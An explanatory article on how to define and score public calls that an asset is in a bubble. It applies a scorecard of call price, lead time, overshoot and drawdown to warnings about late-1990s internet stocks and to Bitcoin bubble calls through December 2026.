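# Calling bubbles in technology markets: Bitcoin, electric vehicles and the problem of timing a collapse

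## What a bubble call claims and how it can be scored

In finance, a bubble usually means a price far above what an asset is worth. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) gives much the same definition and adds that it can be hard to tell whether one is under way. According to the economic historians Quinn and Turner in *The Bubble Triangle* (2020), Daniel Defoe, Jonathan Swift and others first applied the word to financial markets in 1719. In the classic examples, shares in France's Mississippi Company and Britain's South Sea Company rose about tenfold within months in 1719 and 1720, then lost 70% to 90% of their peak value, according to Barlevy's *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025). Commentators have since applied the word to railways, radio, internet stocks and housing, and more recently to Bitcoin, electric-car makers and artificial intelligence.

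A bubble call is a public statement, or a bet, that an asset is in a bubble. Such calls are hard to judge, partly because economists do not agree on what "bubble" means.

### Two definitions

Economic theorists start from value. The fundamental value of an asset is the sum of everything investors can expect it to pay them, with each future payment marked down for the interest the money could have earned in the meantime. Barlevy (2022), in *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist*, writes it roughly like this:

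f(t) = E [ Σ d(t+s) / (1 + R(t, t+s)) ]

Here d is the payment at a future date, R is the interest on a loan from now until then, and E is an expectation, since nobody knows the payments in advance. The asset is a bubble if its price is above f.

It is hard to estimate f. Suppose a share will pay 5 next year and investors discount future money at 7% a year. If the payments grow by 2% a year forever, the share is worth 100. If they grow by 4%, it is worth about 167. At a price of 130, the share is either 30% above its value or 22% below it, and we can't tell which from the price alone. This is why Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, say that any test of the value definition needs a valuation model. Even valuing a house would require guessing its rent in 50 or 100 years. A new technology is harder to value because it has so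 little history. An asset like Bitcoin pays no dividends, so its critics and defenders disagree about what to include in the calculation, even before they estimate any numbers.

Historians and many empirical researchers define a bubble by price alone. Charles Kindleberger, whose 1978 history of financial crises still shapes the subject, called a bubble an "upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes", and Quinn and Turner borrow the phrase. This definition doesn't need a valuation model, but it does need thresholds for the rise and fall. Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of a market that doubles over three years and then halves. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% within two years, so a 45% fall in that time would meet its threshold but not the one in Goetzmann's example.

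The drawback of this definition is that nothing counts as a bubble until its price crashes, so a person who says "this is a bubble" while the price is still rising is making a forecast.

Different episodes also count as bubbles under each definition. Barlevy objects to Kindleberger's definition because a price can rise on good news and then fall on unrelated bad news without ever having been wrong. Theorists have also built models in which an asset is overpriced but never crashes.

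The investment firm GMO counts as a bubble any asset class whose inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-run trend, a test anyone can apply today without waiting for the outcome. Its co-founder, Grantham (2026), reports in *Valuing AI* that in large developed stock markets such episodes had always ended with a full return to the trend, until the one that peaked in December 2021. But the rule implicitly relies on a valuation model, because distance from the old trend is evidence of overpricing only if that trend is still a good guide to worth. Buyers of a new technology usually deny that it is, and they are sometimes right. Grantham's own list of exceptions includes oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market.

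### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist who developed the efficient-market hypothesis (the view that prices reflect all available information), thinks the word "bubble" has almost no meaning. In a debate with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler, which Chicago Booth Review recorded in 2016, Fama asked for a systematic way of identifying bubbles that could predict that they would end. He said nobody's tests had done this. Fama asked "what's the test of that?" when Thaler offered the value definition.

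Thaler partly conceded this point. He said the only clean tests come from unusual cases where anyone can look up what an asset is worth. His favourite example was an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba. Its shares had long traded at 10% to 15% below the value of its holdings, but they jumped to a 70% premium when President Obama announced warmer relations with the island. Thaler claimed only to suspect a bubble in house prices.

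Fama also argues that prices that later look absurd may have been reasonable at the time. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Interview with Eugene Fama* (2007), he recalled that most people in the 1990s expected the internet to revolutionise business, so companies with a head start looked very valuable. On this view, an efficient market makes mistakes in both directions. The market fell too little in the crash of 1929, since prices fell further afterwards, and too much in the crash of 1987.

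Fama also complains about how forecasters are judged. In an interview published by WNIN (2013), he told a reporter that after every crash the media find somebody who predicted it and "that person gets anointed", without anyone checking the person's earlier predictions for luck. He said he would be convinced if Robert Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller, the Yale economist known for warning about both internet stocks and American housing, joked that he probably could if he lived long enough. He was also conceding that big bubbles are too rare for a single career to supply a decent sample.

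Shiller does not think a bubble has to end in a sudden, final burst. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014), he recognises a bubble by the features of a kind of social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the price, and new buyers come in despite their doubts, partly out of envy. He points out that the stock booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reflated within a few years.

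Quinn and Turner use a different list. They look for an asset that has become easy to trade, plentiful money and credit, and crowds of novices buying only to resell, all set off by a new technology or a government policy. They hope the list will help predict bubbles. Its weakness is that, as they admit, it does not reduce to neat measurements and takes judgement to apply. In *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026), Robin Greenwood of Harvard, who has spent years looking for statistical markers of bubbles, applied some of his own to AI stocks. The stocks looked expensive, though less so than at past peaks, and prices were not accelerating much. Greenwood called this an "early bubble", but it is hard to say what later price would show him to be wrong.

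Fama's condition also has a gap, because a bubble can exist without predictable declines, as Engsted (2014) points out in *Fama on bubbles*. If part of an asset's price rests only on the hope of resale and has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, investors who want an average return of 5% will hold it only if it grows by about 17% in every year it survives. That part of the price will almost certainly vanish eventually, but its average return is never low and nobody can say when it will vanish, so a researcher looking for predictable declines would find none.

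So Fama's condition looks too strict as a definition of a bubble, but it seems fair to expect people who make bubble calls to meet it. They are asking others to act on a forecast, and it should be possible to prove a forecast wrong.

### Direction, size and date

Someone who calls a bubble forecasts, at a minimum, that the price will fall. A call with only this forecast is a direction call. The caller may also forecast how far the price will fall, and may give a date, which makes it a timing call. In his January 2026 essay, Grantham forecasts that the US stock market will return to its historic level "sooner or later", which gives a direction and a size but no specific date.

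Predicting only that a price will fall is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it leaves open where the fall starts, and callers seldom specify this. Predicting a fall below today's price is risky and useful to a listener, whereas predicting a fall from whatever peak the price eventually reaches is nearly safe, since most volatile assets drop sharply at some point.

Some calls make no direct claim about the price. In November 2026 Owen Lamont, an economist at the asset manager Acadian, put the chance that AI stocks were already in a bubble at 70%, after saying "not yet" in January (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Giving a probability is more honest than insisting on a prediction, but no single outcome can refute a 70% chance. Testing such estimates would require many of them from the same person, about seven in ten of which should come true, and an agreed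 definition of "bubble".

The most direct way to bet on a bubble call is short selling. The short seller borrows a share, sells it at today's price, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the share falls from 100 to 80, the seller keeps the difference of 20, minus fees. If it rises to 250, the seller loses 150. A short sale turns a vague opinion into a position with an entry price and a profit or loss that can be tracked over time. Because losses have no upper limit, the seller may have to buy back the share before the price falls.

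### A scorecard

Six entries give most of the information needed to judge a call afterwards. The call price is the market price on the day of the call. Lead time is the time from the call to the peak, and overshoot is how far the peak was above the call price, in per cent. Drawdown is the fall from the peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. The fifth entry records whether the price ever fell below the call price, and the sixth is the current price.

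The scorer has to choose the asset beforehand, and the peak too if there have been several booms. In 1996 Lamont published research arguing that the US stock market was overvalued. Fortune (2026) reports that over the next few years the S&P 500 doubled and the technology-heavy Nasdaq tripled, so the overshoot was about 100% on one index and 200% on the other.

In a hypothetical example, a commentator calls an asset a bubble when its price is 100. The price climbs to 250 over 18 months and then drops to 80. The table compares this case with one in which the price drops only to 120.

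| | Low of 80 | Low of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Call price | 100 | 100 |
| Lead time | 18 months | 18 months |
| Overshoot | 150% | 150% |
| Drawdown from the peak | 68% | 52% |
| Ever below the call price? | Yes, by 20% | No |

The price bottomed at 80, so the commentator was right that the boom would end in a crash and that the price would fall below 100. Anyone who stayed out could later buy for 20% less. If the commentator had also said "within a year", that part was wrong. Any claim that the price would halve from 100 was also wrong, because that needed a low of 50. Whether the asset was worth less than 100 on the day of the call remains open, because panicked sellers can push a price below fundamental value.

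If the low were 120 instead, the chart would look almost the same. The price would still have more than halved, and if the fall took less than two years, it would still be a crash by the standard of Greenwood and colleagues. Newspapers would very likely credit the commentator with predicting it. But the price would never have fallen back to 100 after the call, so the crash would have erased only gains made since then. Someone who ignored the warning, bought at 100 and sold at the bottom would have made 20%. A short seller who acted on the warning at 100 could never have closed the position at a profit.

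Whether a rise and fall counts as a bubble also depends on the definition. When Goetzmann and colleagues count bubbles in the US market as a whole, they require the crash to wipe out the entire preceding gain. Measured from 100, the version with a low of 80 therefore counts as a bubble, but the version with a low of 120 does not.

A later recovery can complicate either verdict. Suppose the asset rises to 300 five years after the crash. The crash still happened, and a caller who predicted a fall below 100 was still right if the price reached 80. But someone who bought at 100 and held has tripled their money. When Thaler showed a graph of American house prices rising and collapsing around 2008, Fama objected that it stopped too soon, because prices had since climbed back to the peak. He asked whether the bubble was the rise, the fall or the second rise.

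### How calls escape scoring

The simplest way to keep a bubble call from being proved wrong is to leave out the date. If the price has not fallen yet, the caller can always say that it will. Leaving out the threshold works nearly as well, because the caller can decide after the price falls whether a "severe decline" meant 20% or 80%.

A date that keeps moving is more deceptive, because each forecast looks precise. An analyst who predicts a crash within twelve months every January for six years, and is right only in the sixth, has one hit in six. The public may remember only the hit, which is Fama's point about anointing. Fight Finance's *Asset Bubbles* quotes a 2010 interview in which he remarked that after a fall one can always find people who had said that prices were too high. Counting every call the person made, starting with the earliest, corrects for this.

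Forecasters can also redefine their claim afterwards. Rogelberg (2026), in *One AI bubble has already burst*, reports that by March 2026 John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics had concluded that the AI stock bubble people argued about in late 2025 had already burst and that another, of a rarer kind, was still growing. Higgins may well be right that the two are different. But unless a forecaster names the shares and the size of the fall in advance, an ordinary dip can count as the first bubble bursting and the continuing rise as the second one inflating.

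Callers sometimes have a good explanation for a miss. After US stocks met GMO's test for a bubble at their December 2021 peak, the S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022 and the seven largest technology companies lost almost half their value. But prices never returned to trend. Grantham attributes this to the arrival of ChatGPT, which set off a new boom at the end of that year. He may be right, but the call still counts as a hit on direction and a miss on size, because the rule made no exception for inventions.

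## Warnings about internet stocks, 1996 to 2000

People who call a bubble in a new technology usually compare it with the internet boom of the late 1990s. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange where most young internet companies listed their shares, peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000, more than five times its level in early 1995. By October 2002 it had lost about 78%, according to Stella (2026), in *ECHO*. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, found that internet companies' shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000 and lost all of those gains by the end of 2000.

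An earlier calculation by the same pair, cited in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004), suggests how high these prices were. They would have been justified only if average earnings growth across several hundred internet companies had exceeded that of some of the fastest-growing single firms of the past, and if investors had accepted a return of zero for decades. Few cases of overpricing are clearer, though Fama may be right that the buyers had their reasons. This boom is therefore a good test of how much an early, correct warning is worth.

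### Greenspan and Shiller

The most famous warning came from Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On 5 December 1996, well into a long after-dinner lecture on the history of central banking, he asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" (Greenspan, 1996, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*). He added that these values could then go through unexpected and prolonged declines, as they had in Japan.

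Greenspan didn't answer the question. The passage doesn't mention an index or the size or date of a fall, and it concerns "stocks and other earning assets" in general, not technology companies. He was asking how far a central bank should take share prices into account, and he added that it need not worry about a collapsing bubble that doesn't harm jobs, production or prices. This was barely a prediction that prices would fall, but traders took it as one. Two days later the Los Angeles Times (1996) described the effect as dramatic, but Bloomberg's *Greenspan’s Irrational Exuberance Looks Entrenched, 20 Years On* calls it a "brief interruption" in the rally. Robert Rubin, the Treasury Secretary, had already advised Greenspan not to discuss share prices in public. The R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* reports that Rubin thought such remarks would probably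 backfire and hurt Greenspan's credibility.

If the speech counts as a call, its score depends on which index it is measured against. The table uses closing prices for the Nasdaq and for the S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds.

| | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Call price, 5 December 1996 | 1,300 | 744 |
| Peak, March 2000 | 5,048 | 1,527 |
| Lead time | 39 months | 39 months |
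| Overshoot | 288% | 105% |
| Low, October 2002 | 1,114 | 777 |
| Drawdown from the peak | 78% | 49% |
| Below the call price by then? | Yes, by 14% | No, still 4% above |

The crash erased all of the Nasdaq's gains since Greenspan's speech and a little more, but not all of the S&P 500's. Someone who bought the S&P 500 on the day of the speech and sold at the bottom in 2002 still made a small gain, plus almost six years of dividends. The index did not close below 744, its level on the day of the speech, until early 2009, during a banking crisis that grew out of mortgage lending. The 1996 warning probably doesn't deserve credit for that fall. Since Greenspan was talking about shares in general, the S&P 500 seems the fairer test, and on that test his call failed. Both indexes now stand at many times their 1996 level.

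People who retell this story tend to inflate the numbers. One wrote in a letter to the Financial Times, reprinted by Central Banking, that the Nasdaq rose nearly sixfold after the speech. It rose a little under fourfold.

Shiller's score also depends heavily on which of his warnings is counted. On 3 December 1996, two days before Greenspan's lecture, he and the Harvard economist John Campbell told the Federal Reserve's board that share prices looked high by long-run measures such as their ratio to dividends and earnings. Prices hardly moved in those two days, so the testimony gets the same score as the speech. Shiller held much the same opinion for over three years while the S&P 500 doubled. His book *Irrational Exuberance*, which attributes the boom to euphoric individual investors and to media that fed their excitement, came out in March 2000, the month of the peak. Scored on the book alone,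 his timing looks excellent, because prices rose almost no further and the Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters over the next 31 months. But Fama's complaint about forecasters applies here, so the scoring has to start with the first call.

### Tiger Management

A professor loses little by being three years early, but Julian Robertson was managing other people's money. His firm, Tiger Management, ran hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and the wealthy. He bought shares he thought cheap and sold short those he thought overpriced. In the letter announcing its closure, Tiger Management (2000) reported average returns of 31.7% a year after fees between 1980 and 1998, by which time it managed $21 billion.

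Over the next 18 months Tiger Management's assets shrank to $6 billion, according to Robertson's obituary in Fortune (2022). Client withdrawals accounted for $7.7 billion of the $15 billion decline, so roughly half of it came from losses. Technology shares weren't the only cause. Karchmer (2000), in *Tiger Management closes*, traces the trouble to a $2 billion loss on a bet against the Japanese yen in 1998. After that, investors kept turning away from the unfashionable companies Robertson preferred, such as US Airways, and poured money into technology.

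Tiger sold nearly all its holdings in the most expensive technology stocks during 1999, and Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate from the returns of its Jaguar fund that it was betting modestly against them. In October 1999 the firm raised the wait for clients withdrawing money from three months to six. Even so, the Jaguar fund lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. It then fell another 13.8% in January and February 2000.

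Julian Robertson announced the closure of his hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, on 30 March 2000. In his letter to investors, he wrote that the technology craze was creating "a Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse". It had lasted, he argued, because fund managers could only produce good short-term returns by buying the same shares as everyone else, which pushed prices up further. He wrote that he had "no advantage" in predicting when this would end.

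The Nasdaq had peaked 20 days before Robertson's letter. Within three weeks after it, internet stocks had lost more than half their peak value. Robertson was right that prices would fall and probably right about why, but by then he had sold most of the portfolio to repay his clients.

### Druckenmiller's trades

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for the financier George Soros, also thought technology stocks were overpriced. In early 1999 he sold $200 million of them short. A few months later he bought them back at a loss of $600 million, according to The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog. A loss that size means the shares had roughly quadrupled, unless the fund had added to the bet. By the end of May the fund was down 18% for the year, while the Nasdaq was up 15%. That August, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted Druckenmiller as saying that "we were too early in calling the bursting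 of the internet bubble."

He then switched to betting on technology stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel found in regulatory filings that Soros's firm raised the share of its stock portfolio in expensive technology companies from less than 20% to about 60% between July and September 1999. This time the timing was excellent, because those stocks almost doubled between the end of September and February 2000.

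In January 2000 Druckenmiller decided that prices had become crazy and sold everything. Two younger managers at the firm kept their technology shares, and their small account was soon up about 50% for the year, against 7% for the Quantum fund. In a talk transcribed in The Acquirer's Multiple's *Stanley Druckenmiller* (2018), he recalled that watching them drove him nuts. Around March he bought $6 billion of technology stocks. "I think I missed the top by an hour," he said. Six weeks later he had lost $3 billion on the trade and left Soros.

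Reports from the time broadly support this account, although their figures are not entirely consistent. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) reported that Quantum had lost a fifth of its value, or almost $3 billion, leaving $8.2 billion. A one-fifth fall to that level would be a loss of only about $2 billion, so withdrawals or other funds may explain the difference. *Druckenmiller Will Retire As Soros Shakes Up Firm* describes a smaller trade that followed the same pattern. Quantum bought shares in the gene-research company Celera at $40 in October 1999, sold half of them at about $80 and the rest near $250, then bought back in at $150 before the price halved.

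Druckenmiller called the bubble twice before he lost the $3 billion, first about a year early and then about two months early. The second call would have been good enough if he had not bought back in. He later said of the purchase, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," a remark Brunnermeier quotes in his lecture slides.

### What the other hedge funds did

Two famous managers are too small a sample to show whether sophisticated investors in general fought the boom or joined it. Brunnermeier and Nagel investigated this by looking at investors' actual holdings. Any institution managing more than $100 million of American shares must report them every quarter to the US securities regulator on Form 13F. Brunnermeier and Nagel listed hedge fund managers from directories and tables published before 1998, so that later success could not affect who was included. They found 71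 of these managers in the filings and dropped those whose main business was something other than hedge funds, such as mutual funds. They followed the reports of the remaining 53 from the start of 1998 to the end of 2000.

To find the stocks most likely to be overpriced, they ranked all Nasdaq companies by the ratio of share price to sales and took the top fifth. Profits would have been a poor guide because many of these companies had none. The top fifth quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of 2000. The rest of the Nasdaq rose and fell much less.

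Hedge funds bought heavily. In March 2000 this group of stocks made up 31% of their share portfolios, but only 21% of the whole market. In the third quarter of 1999 alone, the proportion in their portfolios rose from 16% to 29%. Soros probably accounts for a good part of that rise, because every dollar counts equally in the totals and five large managers held about 60% of the shares at the start of the period.

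Form 13F leaves out short sales, so the funds could in principle have been betting against the same stocks out of sight. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel looked at how fund returns moved with the market and with technology stocks, using this equation:

R(fund) = α + β R(market) + γ [R(tech) − R(market)] + ε

Here β measures how closely a fund follows the whole market, and γ measures any extra tilt towards technology. A fund that was secretly short technology stocks would have a negative γ. For an index of funds run by the five largest managers, γ was 0.17, which implies that technology made up about 49% of their net investment in shares. Many funds sold short, but mainly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. Of the fund types in the study, only specialist short sellers had a negative γ, and even they did not target technology in particular until after July 1999. They managed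 only about 0.3% of all hedge fund money.

Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the hedge funds held about twice as much of a technology stock before its peak as after it, whereas popular retellings often say that most of these funds failed to get out in time. Because technology stocks did not all peak together, Brunnermeier and Nagel lined them up by their own peaks instead of by the calendar. Of about 1,000 stocks that peaked in 1999 or 2000, 207 did so in the last quarter of 1999, 285 in the first quarter of 2000 and 198 in the third quarter of 2000. One quarter before the peak, the funds together held an average of 0.54% of a company's shares. By the end of the peak quarter they held 0.40%, and they kept selling as the price fell.

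The funds sold stocks that were about to fall and moved into technology stocks that were still rising. They did not leave the sector as a group in March 2000. A portfolio copying their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while copying their other holdings would have gained almost nothing.

This is decent but limited evidence that the funds knew their stocks were overpriced. Twelve quarters is a short period, and the 4.5% figure passes only the looser of the usual tests for ruling out luck. The averages also reveal little about how many of the 53 managers sold well, since a few big ones could dominate them. Outsiders could not have copied the trades either, because managers have 45 days to file. Still, a later study with broader data had similar results. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that institutions of many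 kinds bought heavily during the rise, with hedge funds the most aggressive, and then sold in March 2000 while individual investors stepped up their buying.

These results fit models in which well-informed investors hold overpriced stocks while prices rise instead of betting against the bubble. They also suggest that the successful managers never needed to forecast the date of the crash. These managers made many smaller decisions about single companies, and could still succeed if some were wrong.

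### Could the lock-up calendar have given a date?

Unlike most explanations of the collapse, such as a change of mood, Ofek and Richardson's relies partly on information that anyone could have looked up beforehand. When a company first sells shares to the public, it usually sells only about a fifth of them. Founders, employees and early backers keep the rest and typically promise not to sell for six months. The company states the length of this lock-up period in its prospectus.

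Ofek and Richardson argue that lock-ups helped keep internet share prices high by making insiders with doubts wait to sell while optimists could still buy. Outsiders who wanted to sell short had trouble borrowing shares. As evidence, they compared each share's market price with the price implied by its options, which are contracts to buy or sell the share later at a fixed price. Traders can normally profit from a gap between the two by selling whichever is more expensive, so large gaps suggest that they could not borrow the share. Shares in internet companies were too expensive relative to their options in 36% of cases, compared with 24% for other companies.

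When a lock-up ended, the doubters could sell. Before the crash, internet stocks fell by as much as a third relative to other internet stocks around the end of their lock-up and in the six months after it, and insiders kept selling throughout that time. Many lock-ups ended close together because so many companies had gone public in 1999. By the summer of 2000, insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion of shares. On this account, there weren't enough new optimists to buy them all, and the existing optimists lost faith too once prices stopped rising.

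Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, tested whether newly released shares caused the crash. If so, share prices should have fallen less at companies whose insiders still could not sell. Schultz sorted 456 internet companies by lock-up status and measured how far their share prices fell between 13 March and 17 April 2000.

| Lock-up status | Loss |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 61% |
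| Ending around that time | 61% |
| Ended more than about three months earlier | 54% |

Internet companies with no new shares coming to market did no better than the rest. Over 56 months, Schultz also found no link between the number of lockup expiries and returns across the sector. There should have been one if, as Ofek and Richardson could argue, falling prices in some internet stocks frightened the owners of all the others. Daily data showed a weak link, which accounted for at most about 13 percentage points of a 58% loss, and for 7 points or fewer when estimated only from data before the crash. The general fall in the stock market accounted for about 42 points. In the published version, Schultz (2008) notes that growth stocks did particularly badly, so the question becomes why those stocks fell when they did.

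Schultz's results don't completely rule out a tipping point, where the market absorbs the selling for months and then suddenly cannot. But a tipping point would have helped a forecaster little, since nobody knew how many shares the optimists could buy.

By the end of November 1999, an investor who believed that expiring lock-ups would bring prices down could have listed nearly every lock-up due to end before June by reading through prospectuses. The list would have shown a surge starting in December, but the dollar amounts would have been guesswork because they depended on future share prices. Over $200 billion of shares became free to sell between December and March, including more than $70 billion in January, and prices kept rising until March. The expiry dates therefore narrowed the timing only to a period of several months.

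A bet on a fall in that period would still have made money. Ofek and Richardson's internet index stood at 830 at the end of November 1999, 1,030 on 1 March 2000 and 430 at the end of April. A short seller who started in late November would have been down about 24% at the beginning of March and up 48% two months later, a far better result than Robertson's or Druckenmiller's. But this is one success, worked out in hindsight from a theory published in 2003, and Schultz's evidence suggests that the lock-ups may have contributed little to the fall.

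## Bitcoin called a bubble, 2011 to 2026

Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin, a digital currency, in 2009. A worldwide network of computers records who owns each coin, and the software caps the supply at 21 million. No company or government stands behind it. Unlike the internet companies of 1999, which had sales and in a few cases went on to make large profits, Bitcoin has no sales or profits. Critics have called it a bubble for most of its history, and its five price crashes provide unusually many chances to check whether they were right.

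| Peak | Price | Later low | Price | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | $32 | November 2011 | $2 | 94% |
| November 2013 | $1,156 | January 2015 | $172 | 85% |
| December 2017 | $19,927 | December 2018 | $3,189 | 84% |
| November 2021 | $68,770 | November 2022 | $15,598 | 77% |
| October 2025 | $126,080 | 5 December 2026, so far | $40,907 | 68% |

The figures for 2013 to 2022 come from *Bitcoin's 411-Day Decline Is Its Longest Ever* (Daodu, 2026). Those for 2011 are rougher because a single exchange, Mt. Gox, handled most of the trading. Prices still differ slightly between exchanges, so Daodu puts the 2025 record at $126,296, while *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) gives $126,080.

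Bitcoin's latest low came on Saturday 5 December 2026. Reuters' *Bitcoin down 13.8% at $41,399* (2026) reports the price that morning. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74* (2026) gives the day's low and a price of about $43,400 late in the evening, 66% below the record. The price had been roughly twice as high a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

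So far, every Bitcoin peak has been higher than the previous peak, and every low higher than the previous low. People who bought near a low have done very well. A coin bought for $172 in January 2015 is now worth about 250 times as much. But lows can fall below earlier peaks. In November 2022 Bitcoin was cheaper than at its peak five years before, and someone who bought at the November 2021 peak is down 37% five years later.

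### Jamie Dimon's "fraud"

On 12 September 2017 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, told an investor conference in New York that Bitcoin was a fraud and would blow up (Reuters, *Bitcoin is a fraud and will blow up, says JPMorgan CEO*, 2017). He also called it "worse than tulip bulbs", according to CoinDesk (2017), and said he would fire any JPMorgan trader caught dealing in it. Business Insider's *Bitcoin slides after Jamie Dimon bashes the cryptocurrency* puts Bitcoin's price at $4,140 just after the remarks.

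| | Dimon's call |
|---|---|
| Call price, 12 September 2017 | $4,140 |
| Peak, December 2017 | $19,927 |
| Lead time | 3 months |
| Overshoot | 381% |
| Low, December 2018 | $3,189 |
| Drawdown from the peak | 84% |
| Below the call price? | Yes, by 23% |
| Price on 5 December 2026 | About $43,400, or 10.5 times the call price |

At first the call looked right. The price fell by more than 10% the next day, though Kelly (2017), in *Bitcoin slides on 'fraud' warning from JPMorgan's Dimon*, notes that it had been falling for a week, since China banned companies from raising money by issuing new digital coins. Ten days after the speech the price was around $3,600. A short seller who acted on Dimon's warning and took a quick profit would have made 13%.

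A short seller who waited for the real collapse did much worse. By mid-December the position was losing almost $15,800 on each coin sold at $4,140. A seller who could bear that loss had to wait until late November 2018 for the price to fall below $4,140 again, and it stayed there for only about four months. The seller could have made at most $951 a coin, by buying back at the exact low.

Dimon didn't recommend shorting Bitcoin. He acknowledged that the price might go much higher first, and the headline of Shen (2017), *Jamie Dimon Thinks Bitcoin Is a ‘Fraud’*, includes the words "But It Can Still Hit $100K". That was sensible advice for short sellers, but it also made his call nearly impossible to refute, since no price up to $100,000 could count against it. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024.

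So Dimon was right that the price would crash, and it fell below his call price. If "blow up" meant that Bitcoin would become worthless, that has not happened in nine years. His reasoning has not held up well either. Ten days after the speech he argued that "the bigger they get, the more governments are going to close them down" (Shen, 2017, *Jamie Dimon Says the Whole Bitcoin Craze Will ‘End Badly’*). China did close its exchanges, but the United States securities regulator approved funds that hold Bitcoin in January 2024, and the US government set up its own Bitcoin reserve in March 2025.

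In January 2018 Dimon told Fox Business that he regretted having called Bitcoin a fraud. Bitcoin was then trading at about $14,600, and it lost 78% of its value over the next eleven months.

### Nine calls compared

Dimon had also said in November 2015, when a bitcoin cost about $400, that Bitcoin would "not survive". The rule is to score a person's first call, so this is the one that counts. It failed, since a bitcoin cost eight times as much even at the bottom of the 2018 crash.

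The table lists Dimon's two calls and seven others. For each, it compares Bitcoin's price at the time of the call with its low in the next crash, or in the crash already under way.

| Call | Call price | Low of the crash | Low against call price | 5 December 2026 against call price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy B. Lee, April 2011 | $1 | $2 | Twice as high | Over 40,000 times |
| Paul Krugman, April 2013 | $90 | $172 | 91% above | 480 times |
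| Krugman, December 2013 | $730 | $172 | 76% below | 60 times |
| Robert Shiller, January 2014 | $800 | $172 | 79% below | 54 times |
| Dimon, November 2015 | $400 | $3,189 | 8 times as high | 109 times |
| Dimon, September 2017 | $4,140 | $3,189 | 23% below | 10.5 times |
| Warren Buffett, January 2018 | $14,900 | $3,189 | 79% below | 2.9 times |
| Nouriel Roubini, October 2018 | $6,250 | $3,189 | 49% below | 7 times |
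| Eugene Fama, January 2025 | $105,000 | $40,907 so far | 61% below | 59% below |

Lee, a technology journalist, published a blog post called "The Bitcoin Bubble" when a coin cost about a dollar. He correctly predicted a crash, but the price first rose about thirtyfold in less than two months. It then fell 94%, which still left it at twice the price when he published the post.

Krugman, the Nobel-winning economist and at the time a *New York Times* columnist, is harder to score because he was mostly writing about something else. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Is Not Antisocial*, his first article on Bitcoin appeared in September 2011 and complained that people were hoarding coins instead of spending them. *The Antisocial Network* (Krugman, 2013) came out in April 2013, just after the price had more than tripled in under two weeks and then halved in a few hours. He wrote that it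 felt like the dot-com era again, but his subject was how people misunderstand money. *Bitcoin Is Evil* (Krugman, 2013), published that December, treated whether Bitcoin was a bubble and whether it was a good thing as separate questions. Counting either 2013 article as a direction call is generous. If both count, the first failed and the second succeeded because the price had risen eightfold in between.

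Shiller was blunter, calling Bitcoin an amazing example of a bubble at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2014. A year later it had lost over three quarters of its price. In January 2018 he told CNBC that it might collapse completely and be forgotten, or might still be around in 100 years, a forecast consistent with almost any outcome.

The investor Warren Buffett told CNBC on 10 January 2018 that cryptocurrencies would almost certainly come to a bad ending. He said he would never sell them short, but would gladly buy a five-year put on every one of them. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price, so the buyer can lose no more than the fee. The five-year term gives his prediction a deadline, but whether he would have made money also depends on when the contract let him sell. A put at the day's price would have let him sell a bitcoin for about $14,900. If he could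 use it only on the final day, in January 2023, it would have expired worthless, because the market price was about $17,400. A put he could use at any time would have paid up to $11,700 in December 2018, after the crash he predicted.

Nouriel Roubini, an economist famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis, told a US Senate committee in October 2018 that crypto was the mother of all scams and bubbles, and that the bubble had already burst. Bitcoin's price had fallen by more than two thirds from its peak, and it halved again over the next nine weeks.

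Fama's call is surprising because he finds the word "bubble" of little use. On the University of Chicago podcast *Capitalisn't* in January 2025, he put the chance of Bitcoin becoming worthless within ten years at close to one. No one else in the table gave a size, a date and a probability. The price rose 20% over the next eight months and has since fallen well below its level when he made the call. The 59% loss is still far short of 100%, but his forecast runs until January 2035.

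After six of the nine calls, Bitcoin's price fell below its level at the time of the call. Four of the six, by Krugman, Shiller, Buffett and Roubini, came after the price had peaked, so they predicted that a crash under way would continue. The other two, by Dimon in 2017 and Fama in 2025, came while the price was rising. The nine callers were either famous or early, so six out of nine is not a reliable success rate for Bitcoin's critics in general.

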